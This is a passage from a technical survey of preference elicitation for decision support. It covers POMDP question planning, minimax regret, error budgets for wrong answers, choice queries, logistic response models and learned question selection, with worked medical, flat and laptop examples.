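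| Outcomes | Decisions | Updates for longer interviews | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 160,000 | 3.3 hours |
| 7 | 7 | 160,000 | 7.7 hours |
| 20 | 30 | 240,000 | 38 hours |

After training, the system needed a few hundredths of a second to choose its next action. Boutilier also trained it to bid for four goods in separate auctions. Three possible bids for each good gave 81 possible decisions, and the 16 outcomes were the sets of goods the user might win. The user's utility did not have to be additive, so a user could want two goods together but neither alone.

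He measured accuracy by the *Bellman error*, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the computer inserts its estimates. The error averaged about 0.025, or 2.5% of the utility scale, in both the four-outcome and the seven-outcome problems. This exceeds the 0.02 penalty for asking a question in the seven-outcome problem, so it can make a worthless question look worth asking or a useful one look not worth asking.

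Errors can also build up over several steps. Hauskrecht shows that, for the standard method, if the Bellman error is at most ε at every belief, the estimated values can be wrong by up to ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.025, this bound is 0.5, or half the utility scale. The actual errors may have been much smaller, but Boutilier's figure is an average over randomly chosen beliefs and questions, so even this bound may not hold.

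Boutilier reports that the system generally asked few questions but frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. In the seven-outcome problem, it sometimes kept asking about the same outcome after it had enough information to make the best decision. He attributes these failures to the crude quadratic estimates. The averaging rule probably contributed, because it overvalues questions in the same way, and a better approximation would not have fixed that.

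To keep the interviews moving, Boutilier added a rule that the system could ask a question only if both answers were reasonably likely. In the seven-outcome problem, this rule excludes many pointless questions, which may partly explain why the two interviews he prints are sensible. In one of them, the system asks about outcomes 6, 4 and 3 before choosing the gamble on outcomes 1 and 2.

### What the plan left out

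The POMDP framework can accommodate utility functions that change over time, either between interviews or in response to a question, and response models learned from data. Boutilier left both to future work.

If questions can change what a user wants, however, the reward must be defined more carefully. Suppose a leading question would raise a patient's utility for the intermediate outcome from 0.5 to 0.7. Treatment A would then be worth 0.7 to her, while treatment B would still be worth 0.6. A system that maximised her utility after the interview could increase its reward by asking the question, even if it learned nothing from her answer. Boutilier's model avoids this by assuming that questions never affect u.

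He also mentions systems that maximise their own utility, such as a shop's profit, and use what they learn about customers to predict purchases. Customers might then want to conceal their preferences. Their answers would depend on how they expected the shop to use the information, which a fixed error rate could not represent.

Later researchers often cited the POMDP formulation but still chose each question without planning ahead. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, a 2005 paper by Darius Braziunas and Boutilier himself that appeared online in 2012, calls the optimal policy "very difficult to compute" and uses myopic questioning. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) also uses myopic questioning, for simplicity. From 2008 onwards, other researchers developed faster ways to solve such POMDPs.

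The loss from myopic questioning may be small when each answer reveals something about many other preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) formulates elicitation as a POMDP but selects each question by how informative it is immediately. In tests with simulated users, the system asked five questions from a list of 15 topics. Even choosing the topics at random came within 0.01 of the best strategy on a five-point scale, because the system could predict the other preferences from almost any set of answers. Bose and colleagues expect planning to matter more when the system can ask fewer questions or has a weaker model of how preferences are related, but did not test this.

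## Deciding without a prior: minimax regret from 2001

The methods of 2000 and 2002 both start from a prior. A new clinic may have no records to learn one from, and records of other patients can misrepresent an unusual patient. The prior for prenatal testing, for example, left out the 19 women who did not finish the interview. Even a good prior supports only statements about averages. A doctor could tell a patient that women with her answers lose 0.02 on average under the recommended strategy, but not that her own loss will be at most 0.02.

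In 2001 Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Ronen Brafman ranked decisions without a prior by using minimax regret, a criterion Leonard Savage had discussed fifty years earlier. In 2003 Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* added a way to choose which questions to ask.

### The largest possible loss

The system keeps a set C of all the utility functions that fit the user's answers so far. If she says an outcome's utility is at least 0.6, the system removes every function that assigns it a lower value. It does not treat any function left in C as more likely than another.

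The *pairwise regret* of choosing d when d′ was available is the most that the user could lose by it:

PR(d, d′) = max over u in C of [EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)]

The *maximum regret* of d is its largest pairwise regret against any alternative:

MR(d) = max over d′ of PR(d, d′)

The system recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret, and that smallest value is the *minimax regret*. When C consists of a lower and an upper bound on each outcome's utility, pairwise regret is easy to compute. The system sets an outcome's utility to its upper bound if d′ makes the outcome more likely than d does, and to its lower bound otherwise.

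In the two-treatment example, C at first contains every value of u from 0 to 1. If the system prescribes A, the worst case is u = 0, where B would have been better by 0.6. If it prescribes B, the worst case is u = 1, where A would have been better by 0.4. It therefore prescribes B, with a minimax regret of 0.4. If the patient answers yes to the question about 0.6, A is at least as good as B for every remaining u, and if the patient answers no, B is at least as good as A, so either answer reduces the minimax regret to zero.

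A doctor can explain such a bound to a patient by saying that, if the patient's answers are right, no other treatment would have been better for them by more than this amount. The bound also protects minorities. In the earlier example, one patient in twenty lost 0.3 because the expected loss was too small to justify a question. A system that used minimax regret would find a possible loss of at least 0.3 and ask.

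An even more cautious rule chooses the decision with the highest guaranteed utility, but it can make useful questions look pointless. Treatment B guarantees 0.6 before the question. After a yes, A also guarantees 0.6, and after a no, B still guarantees 0.6. The answer never raises the highest guarantee, although it may show that the patient would do much better with A.

### Which question reduces regret

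Wang and Boutilier compared three rules for choosing the next standard gamble. Suppose a user can have any one of three outcomes for certain, and each could have any utility from 0 to 1. Whichever outcome the system picks, the maximum regret is 1. If the system asks whether the first outcome has a utility of at least l and the user says yes, it can pick that outcome with a maximum regret of 1 − l. If the user says no, the maximum regret is still 1, because the other two outcomes could still have any utility from 0 to 1.

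The first rule picks the question with the best guaranteed improvement. Here no question guarantees any improvement, so the system stops without asking anything. The second rule averages the improvements after a yes and a no. This average is l/2, so the rule sets l to 1. The user will almost certainly say no to that question, and the system will learn nothing. The third rule, *maximum expected improvement*, weights the improvements by the probability of each answer. If every utility is equally likely, the expected improvement is l(1 − l), which is largest at l = 0.5.

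The third rule uses a prior only to choose questions, so a bad prior may lengthen the interview but does not weaken the bound on regret.

Wang and Boutilier tested the rules on a simulated bidder in three auctions, with 27 possible decisions and eight outcomes. They drew 40 utility functions at random and allowed up to 40 questions for each. The first rule always stopped within five questions, with an average bound of 0.8 and an average true regret of 0.3. The second still had a bound of 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than asking random questions. Maximum expected improvement brought the bound below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. It also did best with four auctions, which gave 81 decisions and 16 outcomes, and in a choice among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco with 64 outcomes.

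The true regret fell much faster than the bound. In the three-auction problem, it was under 0.1 after five questions, and the other fifteen or so mostly served to prove that the recommendation was already good. That proof may justify taking an hour of a patient's time before surgery, but it hardly justifies asking someone fifteen more questions about a flight.

All three rules are myopic, and dropping the prior does not change that. In the seven-outcome problem, the safe outcome has a maximum regret of 0.3, because it may be worth only 0.7 while the right gamble may be worth 1. The best first question is about outcome 6, but the maximum regret is still 0.3 after either answer.

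### Halving the largest gap, or testing the current recommendation

A product with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million possible configurations. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) made such problems manageable by writing the utility function as a sum of terms that each cover a few features. If the terms cover 19 overlapping pairs of features, for example, the system has only 76 numbers to learn.

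Their *halve largest gap* strategy takes the number with the widest range of possible values and asks whether it lies above or below the middle of that range. This reduces uncertainty evenly and gives the best theoretical guarantee, but it may ask many questions about features that hardly affect the choice. It can be slow even with a single unknown. In the two-treatment example, it starts at 0.5 and needs six questions to bring the regret to zero for a patient whose true u is 0.61.

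The *current solution* strategy focuses on what could change the current recommendation. *Preference Modelling and Learning* (Viappiani, 2014) illustrates its simplest form, in which the system asks the user to compare the recommended option with the one she might most regret missing. In the two-treatment example, it asks her to choose between B and A, which is the same as the question about 0.6.

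Viappiani's example has six items, each scored on two features. Suppose the items are flats scored for size and location, and the user's utility is a weighted average of the two scores. The weight w that the user gives to location is unknown to the system.

| Flat | Size | Location | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| b | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| c | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| d | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| e | 15 | 6 | 10 |
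| f | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The system recommends flat a. The user would regret this most if she cared only about size, because flat f would then be 6 points better. The system therefore asks whether she prefers a or f, which score equally when w = 0.3. If she prefers a, her w is at least 0.3, and the maximum regret of a falls to 2. If she prefers f, the system recommends flat e, because e is at most 1 point worse than the best flat for every w up to 0.3.

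Halving the gap would do slightly better here, because asking whether w is above 0.5 reduces the regret to 0.5 or 1.5. But this example has only one unknown weight, so halving cannot pick an irrelevant one to ask about. When Boutilier and colleagues tested problems with many unknowns, the current solution strategy worked much better than halving. A third strategy did almost as well with far less computing, but without the same guarantee on the quality of the decision.

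### What the prior was good for

Ignoring a reliable prior can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that nine patients in ten value the intermediate outcome at 0.8 and the tenth values it at 0.1. Treatment A is then worth 0.73 on average and B is worth 0.6. If the clinic must decide without asking, it would prescribe A using the prior. If it instead minimised the maximum regret over all values of u from 0 to 1, it would prescribe B, which is worth 0.2 less than A to nine patients in ten.

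Minimax regret can also make a recommendation depend on options the system would never recommend. In the table, flat d has a maximum regret of 7 because the user might prefer flat c. If somebody else rents c, the maximum regret of d falls to 5 while that of a stays at 6, so the system switches from a to d even though neither flat has changed and neither has the user. A system that averaged over a uniform prior for w would recommend a in both cases.

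The method still needs the utility functions to share a common scale, because doubling one of them can change which option has the smallest maximum regret, just as it can change which has the highest average utility.

Low regret on one decision may not carry over to the next. Suppose a patient says no at 0.6 and the system prescribes B with zero regret. If B then becomes unavailable and the clinic offers a treatment with a 30% chance of the best outcome, the system knows only that u is between 0 and 0.6. Both the new treatment and A have a maximum regret of 0.3. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises this problem for transplant policies, where the available options keep changing. It therefore aims to learn each stakeholder's utility function closely enough to reuse it, which is a stricter goal than small regret over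 one set of policies.

### Decisions in sequence

Many medical plans involve several decisions, and the number of possible plans can grow very quickly as decisions are added. In 2017, Benabbou and Perny noted in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* that some decision trees with d levels have on the order of 2^(2^d) plans that could each be optimal, which is about four billion for d = 5.

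Their method works backwards from the last decisions. At each decision point, it collects the plans that could follow and discards those that are not best for any utility function that is still possible. If the minimax regret among the remaining plans is too high, the user answers questions until it is low enough. The method then keeps a single plan for that point and moves one step back. Later answers can only shrink the set of possible utility functions, so no discarded plan has to be reconsidered.

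Small losses at successive decisions can add up. If the user will accept a total loss of δ (delta) and the longest path through the tree contains η (eta) decisions, the method therefore allows a regret of at most δ/η at each decision. With δ = 0.06 and three decisions, the limit is 0.02. Benabbou and Perny prove that regret stays within this limit once the system knows every relevant utility to within δ/(2η), or 0.01 in this example. Each question halves the range of possible utilities for one outcome, so seven questions per outcome are always enough, and fewer are usually needed.

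Benabbou and Perny chose standard gambles over the current solution strategy, which would ask the user to compare whole plans, because a plan with many possible results is hard to take in. Standard gambles are easier to answer, but the certainty effect may bias the answers.

### Forty students looking for a flat

Most of the evidence for these methods came from simulated users, but *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) reports a study with 40 people. UTPREF helps students find rental accommodation. It keeps an incomplete model of the user's utility function and recommends by minimax regret. Braziunas and Boutilier asked whether it finds the best or nearly the best flat, whether people understand and accept minimax regret, and whether questions that are valid in decision theory produce more accurate utilities.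 Later papers on minimax regret cite the study as practical evidence for the method.

The validity of questions matters because UTPREF's utility function is a sum of overlapping terms. Suppose one term covers rent and the number of rooms, and another covers the number of rooms and the distance to campus. Adding 0.1 to the first term for every two-room flat and subtracting 0.1 from the second leaves every flat's total unchanged, so a question about one term alone has no definite answer. A valid question must fix the remaining features, for example by asking about rent and rooms in flats at the same distance from campus, which makes it longer and harder to read.

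Decision quality is also harder to measure with people than in a simulation. A simulation stores the user's utility function, so it can calculate regret exactly. Experimenters cannot observe a student's utility function, so they must compare the recommendation with another of her judgements, such as the flat she picks after looking through the list herself. If people construct their preferences, the program's questions may have influenced that judgement too, so a match might not show that the recommendation was good.

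### A guarantee that depends on every answer

Like the 2000 program, the system assumes every answer is true. If a patient's u is 0.9 and she wrongly says it is below 0.6, the system prescribes B and reports a regret of zero, although her true regret is 0.3. Wang and Boutilier left such errors to future work, and Viappiani lists them as a limitation of the method.

The system is also unlikely to discover the mistake. After the no at 0.6, it has no reason to ask about higher values, because it has ruled them out. Any further gamble about this outcome will use a threshold between 0 and 0.6, and the patient can answer truthfully without contradicting herself. In general, a question is useful to such a system only if both possible answers are consistent with the user's earlier ones. The answers in a well-designed interview will therefore look consistent however many of them are wrong.

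Long interviews make this worse. If each answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, the rate in Boutilier's experiments, all 20 answers are right in only 54% of interviews. At 11%, the rate implied by Spicer and colleagues' repeated gambles, all 20 are right in only 10%. A wrong answer does not always lead to a bad decision, but it means the bound is no longer guaranteed. The 20 questions that brought Wang and Boutilier's bound below 0.1 would therefore rarely establish it for a real person. A Bayesian response model handles errors better, because each wrong answer only shifts the probabilities.

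Many recent methods still assume that users answer accurately. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) makes questions easier by showing only a few attributes at a time and letting users reply that none of them matters, but it assumes that the utility function is fixed and that the answers are consistent with it.

### A budget for errors

One remedy is to assume a limit on how many answers are wrong. The main method of *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) assumes consistent answers, but an appendix adds a switch for each answer that makes the system ignore it. At most a set fraction of the switches may be on. If one answer may be wrong, a single no at 0.6 rules nothing out, so the regret stays at 0.4. Two noes bring it to zero, since at least one must be right. After a no and a yes, the system has to ask a third time.

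Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, limit the total size of the errors instead. If a user says that she prefers x to y, the system concludes only that

u(x) − u(y) ≥ −ε

where ε (epsilon) is the error in that answer. The errors in all the answers together may not exceed a budget, Γ (gamma). Vayanos and colleagues consider this more realistic than counting wrong answers, because it allows a user to be wrong only when she finds the two options nearly equal.

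In the two-treatment example, with a budget of 0.1, a no at 0.6 means only that u is at most 0.7. The system still prescribes B, but reports a regret of 0.1 instead of zero. If the patient says no a second time, the two errors together can total at most 0.1, so u can be at most 0.65 and the regret falls to 0.05.

This budget does not cover the patient whose u is 0.9. To include her, Γ must be at least 0.3, and then the question reduces the regret only from 0.4 to 0.3. If Γ is 0.4, the question does not reduce it at all. The budget works well for small slips but badly for misunderstandings. A limit on the number of errors handles misunderstandings better, because if the patient misreads the question once and answers correctly the next two times, the system can discard her first answer however large the error was.

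Somebody also has to choose the budget Γ. Vayanos and colleagues suggest assuming that random shocks affect how much the user likes each option, and setting Γ to cover the resulting errors with a chosen probability. For shocks with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 95% coverage, their formula gives a budget of about 0.12 for one question and 0.37 for ten. This brings back a probability distribution, though over errors rather than tastes. The formula also assumes that the shocks average out. If the standard gamble instead inflates every answer by 0.1, ten answers could need a budget of 1.

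The method of Vayanos and colleagues also takes a lot of computation. It chooses questions with the final recommendation in mind, so it has to consider every pattern of answers, and ten questions with two possible answers each have 1,024 patterns. Just evaluating a given list of questions can be intractable, even with only two options to recommend. Vayanos and colleagues developed faster procedures for interviews of eight to ten questions, and in tests on artificial data their recommendations had lower worst-case regret than those of earlier methods.

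They designed the method for decisions such as allocating housing in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and fewer than 23,000 units had become available in a year. An agency that chooses a policy for so many people can wait hours for a computation and tolerate a repeated question or two. It can also justify a cautious bound to the public more easily than a prior over its own officials' values.

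### Accurate answers and the wrong theory

A bound can fail even if the user makes no mistake. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, points out that the standard process assumes people follow expected utility theory. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) shows that a system making this assumption can exclude the true preferences of someone who instead follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly.

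Kahneman and Tversky's gambles show how this could happen. Most people preferred 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. On a scale where 4,000 is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the system infers that 3,000 is worth at least 0.8. Suppose the real decision is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The first is then worth at least 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and the second exactly 0.2, so the system recommends the first with zero regret, even though 65% of people preferred the second.

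An error budget of 0.1 would allow 3,000 to be worth as little as 0.7, and the reported regret would rise from zero to 0.025. The system would still recommend the first gamble, because the second has a maximum regret of 0.05.

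## Faster policies and noisy choices, 2008 to 2024

By the mid-2000s a system could plan its questions using a prior or bound its losses without one, but two practical obstacles remained. Boutilier's computer had needed 38 hours to prepare for interviews about 20 outcomes, and the interviews consisted of standard gambles, which people find hard to answer. Researchers found shortcuts for planning from 2008, and from 2009 they showed how to replace gambles with choices from a short list, which also required a more realistic model of people's mistakes.

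### Sorting beliefs

Doshi and Roy (2008), in *The Permutable POMDP*, considered systems that must identify one goal among many, such as a robotic wheelchair finding out where its user wants to go. The hidden state is the destination. At each step the wheelchair can ask an open question, ask the user to confirm a particular destination, or set off.

Suppose there are five destinations, all equally likely at first. The speech recogniser returns the right one half the time and otherwise returns one of the other four at random. If it returns "kitchen", the belief becomes 0.5 for the kitchen and 0.125 for each of the others. In Doshi and Roy's test problem, acting on the right goal earns 100 points and acting on a wrong one loses 200, so the expected score for setting off now is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, and the wheelchair should ask again. If the recogniser had returned "garden", the numbers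 and the conclusion would be the same. The right type of action depends on how the probability is spread, but not on which destination has which share.

There are 120 ways to assign five different probabilities to five destinations, and more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten to ten. A standard solver treats the resulting beliefs as unrelated. Doshi and Roy keep only the version sorted from the most likely destination to the least likely. To use the finished plan, the system sorts its current belief the same way, looks up the type of action (for example, "confirm the most likely destination") and fills in the actual destination.

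This works if V(b) = V(πb) for every belief b and every relabelling π of the goals. Doshi and Roy prove that this equality holds when each action has a counterpart under every relabelling, with the same reward, the same chances of each relabelled observation and the same chances of a change of goal. For example, "drive to the kitchen" has "drive to the garden" as its counterpart, and the open question is its own counterpart. The prior need not be uniform, because the conditions concern only rewards, observations and changes of goal.

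Sorting also speeds up planning. In the exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, each policy tree has a value in each state. If a tree is worth 10, 100 and 40 under three goals, and the sorted belief is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the tree's expected value is 7 + 20 + 4 = 31. Relabelling the goals produces other trees with the same three values in a different order. The best of them pairs the highest value with the most likely goal, and so on down, which gives an expected value of 70 + 8 + 1 = 79. The solver can find this tree by sorting the values, without trying all six orders.

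Doshi and Roy tested the method in simulations with 5 to 50 goals. They compared it with a standard solver that limits computation by calculating values only at a sample of beliefs. When both methods sampled 50 beliefs per goal, they earned similar rewards, but the sorted version was orders of magnitude faster. When both were limited to 100 beliefs in total, the standard solver's rewards fell as the number of goals grew, while the sorted version stayed close to the best possible reward and needed only 11 beliefs.

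The simulated users also had a 1% chance of changing their goal at each question, whereas Boutilier's users never changed their utilities. A user therefore has about a 90% chance of keeping the same goal through ten questions, so the system has to give old answers slightly less weight than new ones.

### When goals are not interchangeable

The symmetry fails when some mistakes are worse than others or some goals are easier to confuse. For example, a clinic cannot swap the labels if giving a weak drug to a patient who needs a strong one is more dangerous than the reverse.

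Boutilier's seven-outcome problem does not qualify either, because it is only partly symmetric. A gamble on one pair of outcomes is worth 0.5 if the user loves a neighbouring pair but only 0.05 if she loves a more distant one, so relabelling the pairs can change the payoffs. Of the 720 ways to relabel the six pairs, only the 12 rotations and reflections of the ring preserve the payoffs.

If a speech recogniser makes more errors in a noisy room than in a quiet one, Doshi and Roy suggest sorting the goals separately for each condition. If the symmetry is only approximate, they suggest that the solver can first plan as if it were exact, then use the result as a starting point for the true problem.

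If a user has ten preferences about a flight, each with ten possible values, there are ten billion possible combinations. Doshi and Roy's method can handle each preference separately if they are independent, but a traveller's preferences may not be, since her date may restrict which flights she can take. Ko, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Structured Parameter Elicitation*, store the belief as a set of linked tables, each covering a few related preferences, and sort the values within each table to find equivalent beliefs. Their quick sorting procedure misses some of them, because finding them all could take too long.

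They tested this on simulated booking dialogues. They first ran SARSOP, one of the fastest general POMDP solvers of the time, until it converged or ran out of memory, then ran their own methods until these matched or beat its reward. SARSOP could not load the largest problem, so for that one they ran their own methods to the highest reward these could reach.

| Combinations of preferences | SARSOP | Linked tables | Linked tables with sorting |
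|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,275 s | 126 s | 66 s |
| 2,401 | 7,549 s | 1,870 s | 2 s |
| 3,125 | 12,236 s | 898 s | 51 s |
| About 10 million | Could not load | 8,364 s | 132 s |

These methods suit requests with a definite right answer, such as where a user wants to go. They are less useful when a patient is weighing treatments, because a second-best recommendation may be nearly as good as the best.

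### Choosing from a short list

A *choice query* asks the user to pick the best of a small set of options. A shopper can probably say which of two laptops she prefers, even if she cannot say what odds would make her gamble on a laptop.

Such a list can serve as a recommendation, where the user takes whatever she picks. It can also serve as a question, where the system learns from her pick and then recommends whatever now looks best, even if that was not on the list. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that if users pick without error, the best list to recommend is also a best list to ask about. This is not obvious, because a list of safe favourites might seem to reveal little about the user. They had obtained a matching result for minimax regret in 2009.

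Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give an example with four laptops. Half the customers are video editors, who care only about speed, and half are travelling executives, who care only about battery life.

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
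| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest averages, but a list of these two gives every customer a utility of only 0.6, while a list of laptops 1 and 4 gives everyone 1. The two lists are equally good as questions, because the customer's choice from either one reveals their type, and the system can then recommend laptop 1 or 4. The best list to recommend is therefore also an optimal question, though not the only one.

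The proof generalises this example. Take any list S and use it as a question. For each possible pick, note what the system would recommend afterwards, and collect these recommendations into a new list T. If S contains laptops 2 and 3, T contains laptops 1 and 4. Now let the user choose freely from T. She does at least as well as she would have done after answering S, because T includes whatever the system would have recommended to her. Write R for a list's value as a recommendation, Q for its value as a question, and S* for the best list to recommend. Then

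Q(S*) ≥ R(S*) ≥ R(T) ≥ Q(S)

The first step holds because the system can always give the user what she picked from S*. The second holds because no list is a better recommendation than S*. So no list S can be a better question than S*.

The system therefore never needs to ask about imaginary products, a practice that behavioural researchers often criticise. The user can stop whenever she sees something she likes, because the products in each question are also the best available set of that size to recommend.

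The two-treatment question was a choice query of this kind. Recommending a list of treatments A and B is worth 0.68, the same as asking the question.

The theorem covers only the next question, so myopia remains a problem, but choice queries can reduce it. In the seven-outcome problem, no question about a single outcome had any value. Suppose the system asks the user to choose between the safe outcome and a gamble on one pair. One user in six loves that pair and takes the gamble, so the list is worth 0.95/6 + 5 × 0.75/6 = 0.783. The question adds 0.033, more than its cost of 0.02. By offering one gamble after another, a myopic system would identify the loved pair after 3.33 questions on average and net 0.883. The best plan nets 0.897, and asking nothing nets 0.75. If each question cost 0.04, however, the myopic system would ask nothing, although the same series would still net 0.817.

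The theorem also saves computing time, because evaluating a list as a recommendation is easier than working out what the system would do after every answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, timed four methods on a database of 506 options. A direct search for the most valuable question took two weeks, and a search for the best list to recommend took two days. A greedy method, which adds one option at a time, took 0.93 seconds. The fastest took 0.05 seconds. It starts with a list and repeats the replacement step from the proof until the list stops changing.

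With error-free answers, the greedy method always achieves at least 75% of the best possible utility for a list of two. The guarantee applies to the list's total utility, not to the improvement from asking. If the best single option already provides 80% of the best possible utility, the method isn't guaranteed to improve on it. In the laptop example, the greedy method starts with laptop 2 or 3 and ends with a list worth 0.8, when the best list is worth 1.

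### Mistakes between close options

Boutilier's fixed error rates make people as likely to confuse a favourite with a disaster as to confuse two near-equals. The *logistic response model* makes errors likelier between close options. It gives the probability that a user with utility function u picks x from a list S as

P(x) = e^(γu(x)) / Σ_y e^(γu(y))

where the sum covers every option y on the list. For two options this becomes

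P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ[u(x) − u(y)]))

Here γ (gamma) measures how accurately the user chooses and is unrelated to the discount factor. At γ = 0 she picks at random, and as γ grows she makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose γ = 5. If two options have utilities 1 and 0.99, the user picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)) = 0.512. If the utilities are 1 and 0, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−5)) = 0.993. With a fixed error rate of 10%, the probability would be 0.9 for both pairs. The table also shows the average utility a user loses if she receives the option she picks.

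| Utilities of the pair | Wrong answers, fixed rate | Wrong answers, logistic | Average loss, fixed rate | Average loss, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.99 | 10% | 49% | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.66 and 0.33 | 10% | 16% | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| 1 and 0 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.100 | 0.007 |

Under the logistic model, the average loss is greatest when the gap is moderate, because mistakes are then both fairly common and fairly serious. For a pair, the loss peaks at about 0.279/γ, when the gap is about 1.28/γ. With γ = 5, this maximum is 0.056. For a list of three, the maximum rises to 0.463/γ.

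In the two-treatment example, a patient with γ = 10 would answer wrongly 13.7% of the time, averaged over the prior. Because most of these errors would occur when little was at stake, the question would still be worth 0.065, compared with 0.044 under a fixed error rate of 13.7%.

Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem still holds when users err at a fixed rate, provided that the system may also choose a shorter list. Under the logistic model it holds only approximately. The best list of two to recommend, used as a question, is worth at most 0.279/γ less than the best question. This bound is small when γ is large, but at γ = 1, where a user would choose the worst option over the best 27% of the time, it can exceed the total possible gain. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five items and γ = 1, the best question is worth 0.020, while the best list to recommend is worth only 0.005 as a question.

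Under this model, doubling every utility and halving γ leaves all the answer probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot reveal whether a user cares little or answers carelessly. The model also implies that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. But if a shop adds a near-copy of laptop 1, the copy will probably take more customers from laptop 1 than from laptop 4. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that the assumption of fixed relative odds is controversial.

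The model also does not cover systematic errors, such as those of the students who chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people often construct preferences while deciding, but argue that a system still has to uncover them. This is reasonable if the preference lasts once the list is no longer shown.

### Simulated flat-hunters

The evidence that choice queries lead to good recommendations quickly comes from simulated users with randomly generated utility functions. Viappiani and Boutilier ran one set of tests on a database of 187 student flats, each described by ten features. When each list had two flats and the answers contained no errors, the greedy method found the best flat after about 10 to 15 questions, almost as quickly as an exhaustive search.

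The next experiments added logistic errors and used lists of three options. The greedy method found the best flat in about five questions with γ = 20 and about twelve with γ = 5. Utilities in this database went up to around 5 instead of the usual 1, so γ = 5 produced fewer serious mistakes than it normally would. On a database of 506 houses with γ = 5, the greedy method occasionally got stuck on a house that was not the best. The method based on repeated replacement did better there, although it has a weaker guarantee.

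Longer lists can also reduce utility when people make mistakes. In another test with logistic errors, the utility of the greedy method's lists peaked at eight flats and then slowly declined, because each extra flat gave the user another chance to choose badly.

The program chose each question in a fraction of a second, but updating its belief was sometimes slower. It represented that belief by 50,000 sample utility functions and usually had to draw new ones after every four to eight questions. Drawing them took 30 to 60 seconds, which would have been too slow for a live shopping site.

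### Learning from earlier interviews

In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024) choose questions without an explicit response model or a belief about the user's utility function. They train a neural network on the questions, answers and user satisfaction with the final recommendation from earlier sessions. Given the answers so far, the network predicts how the user would answer any further question and how satisfied she would be if the session ended now.

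These predictions are enough to calculate the value of information. Suppose the network predicts a satisfaction of 0.62 if a film site makes its recommendation immediately. If the site first asks whether the user likes science fiction, the network predicts 0.80 after a yes, which has a 30% chance, and 0.60 after a no. Asking the question therefore raises expected satisfaction by 0.04, to 0.66.

The system can also look several questions ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method used in game-playing programs. It simulates possible series of questions and answers, focusing mostly on the promising ones. The search runs during the session, unlike Boutilier's planner, so it only has to consider what might follow the answers the user has already given. *Preference Construction* (2025) combines the same kind of search with a Bayesian belief.

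Martin and colleagues tested the approach on two sets of film ratings and one of music reviews. They built simulated users from the ratings and let the system ask each one up to ten yes-or-no questions about genres or tags. With the same search method and computing budget, the model-free version usually ran faster and led to better recommendations than a version with an explicit belief. This is a strong result because the simulated users had linear utilities and answered according to the logistic formula, as an explicit model would assume. But only the choice of questions was model-free, since the program that made the final recommendations still used a Bayesian belief.

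The tests provide less support for planning ahead. Exhaustive search generally led to better recommendations than tree search, although on the two larger data sets it was practical only when looking one question ahead. Tree search was mainly useful for saving time when there were many possible questions.

A system trained on user satisfaction can learn to correct for misleading answers. If people who say they love documentaries turn out to be happier with thrillers, the network can learn to recommend thrillers to them. An explicit response model could correct for this mismatch only if its designer had anticipated it. The learned correction is only as good as the measure of satisfaction, and many sites would have to use a substitute such as time spent watching. A clinic would have to wait years to learn how patients felt about their treatment, and it could not observe how they would have felt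 about the alternative.

The simulations could not test the effect of question order on answers, because the simulated users had fixed tastes and their answers did not depend on earlier questions. The most accurate of the five network designs that Martin and colleagues compared ignored the order, which made sense for such users. The answers of Lenert and colleagues' volunteers did depend on the search procedure, so the same design would discard information needed to interpret those answers.

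## Learning from behaviour as well as answers: assistance models from 2007

In the methods described so far, the system asks questions first and decides afterwards. From 2007, researchers built models in which an assistant learns from what people do as well as what they say, and starts helping before it is sure what the person wants. Someone helping a cook does the same when he sees her take out flour and eggs, guesses that she is baking a cake, and turns on the oven without asking.

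### Inferring a goal from ordinary actions

In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a POMDP in which the hidden state is the user's current goal, such as the dish she is cooking. A longer paper with the same title, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), added theory and further experiments. The user's ordinary actions take the place of answers. After she does a in situation s, the assistant updates its belief about her goal g by Bayes' rule:

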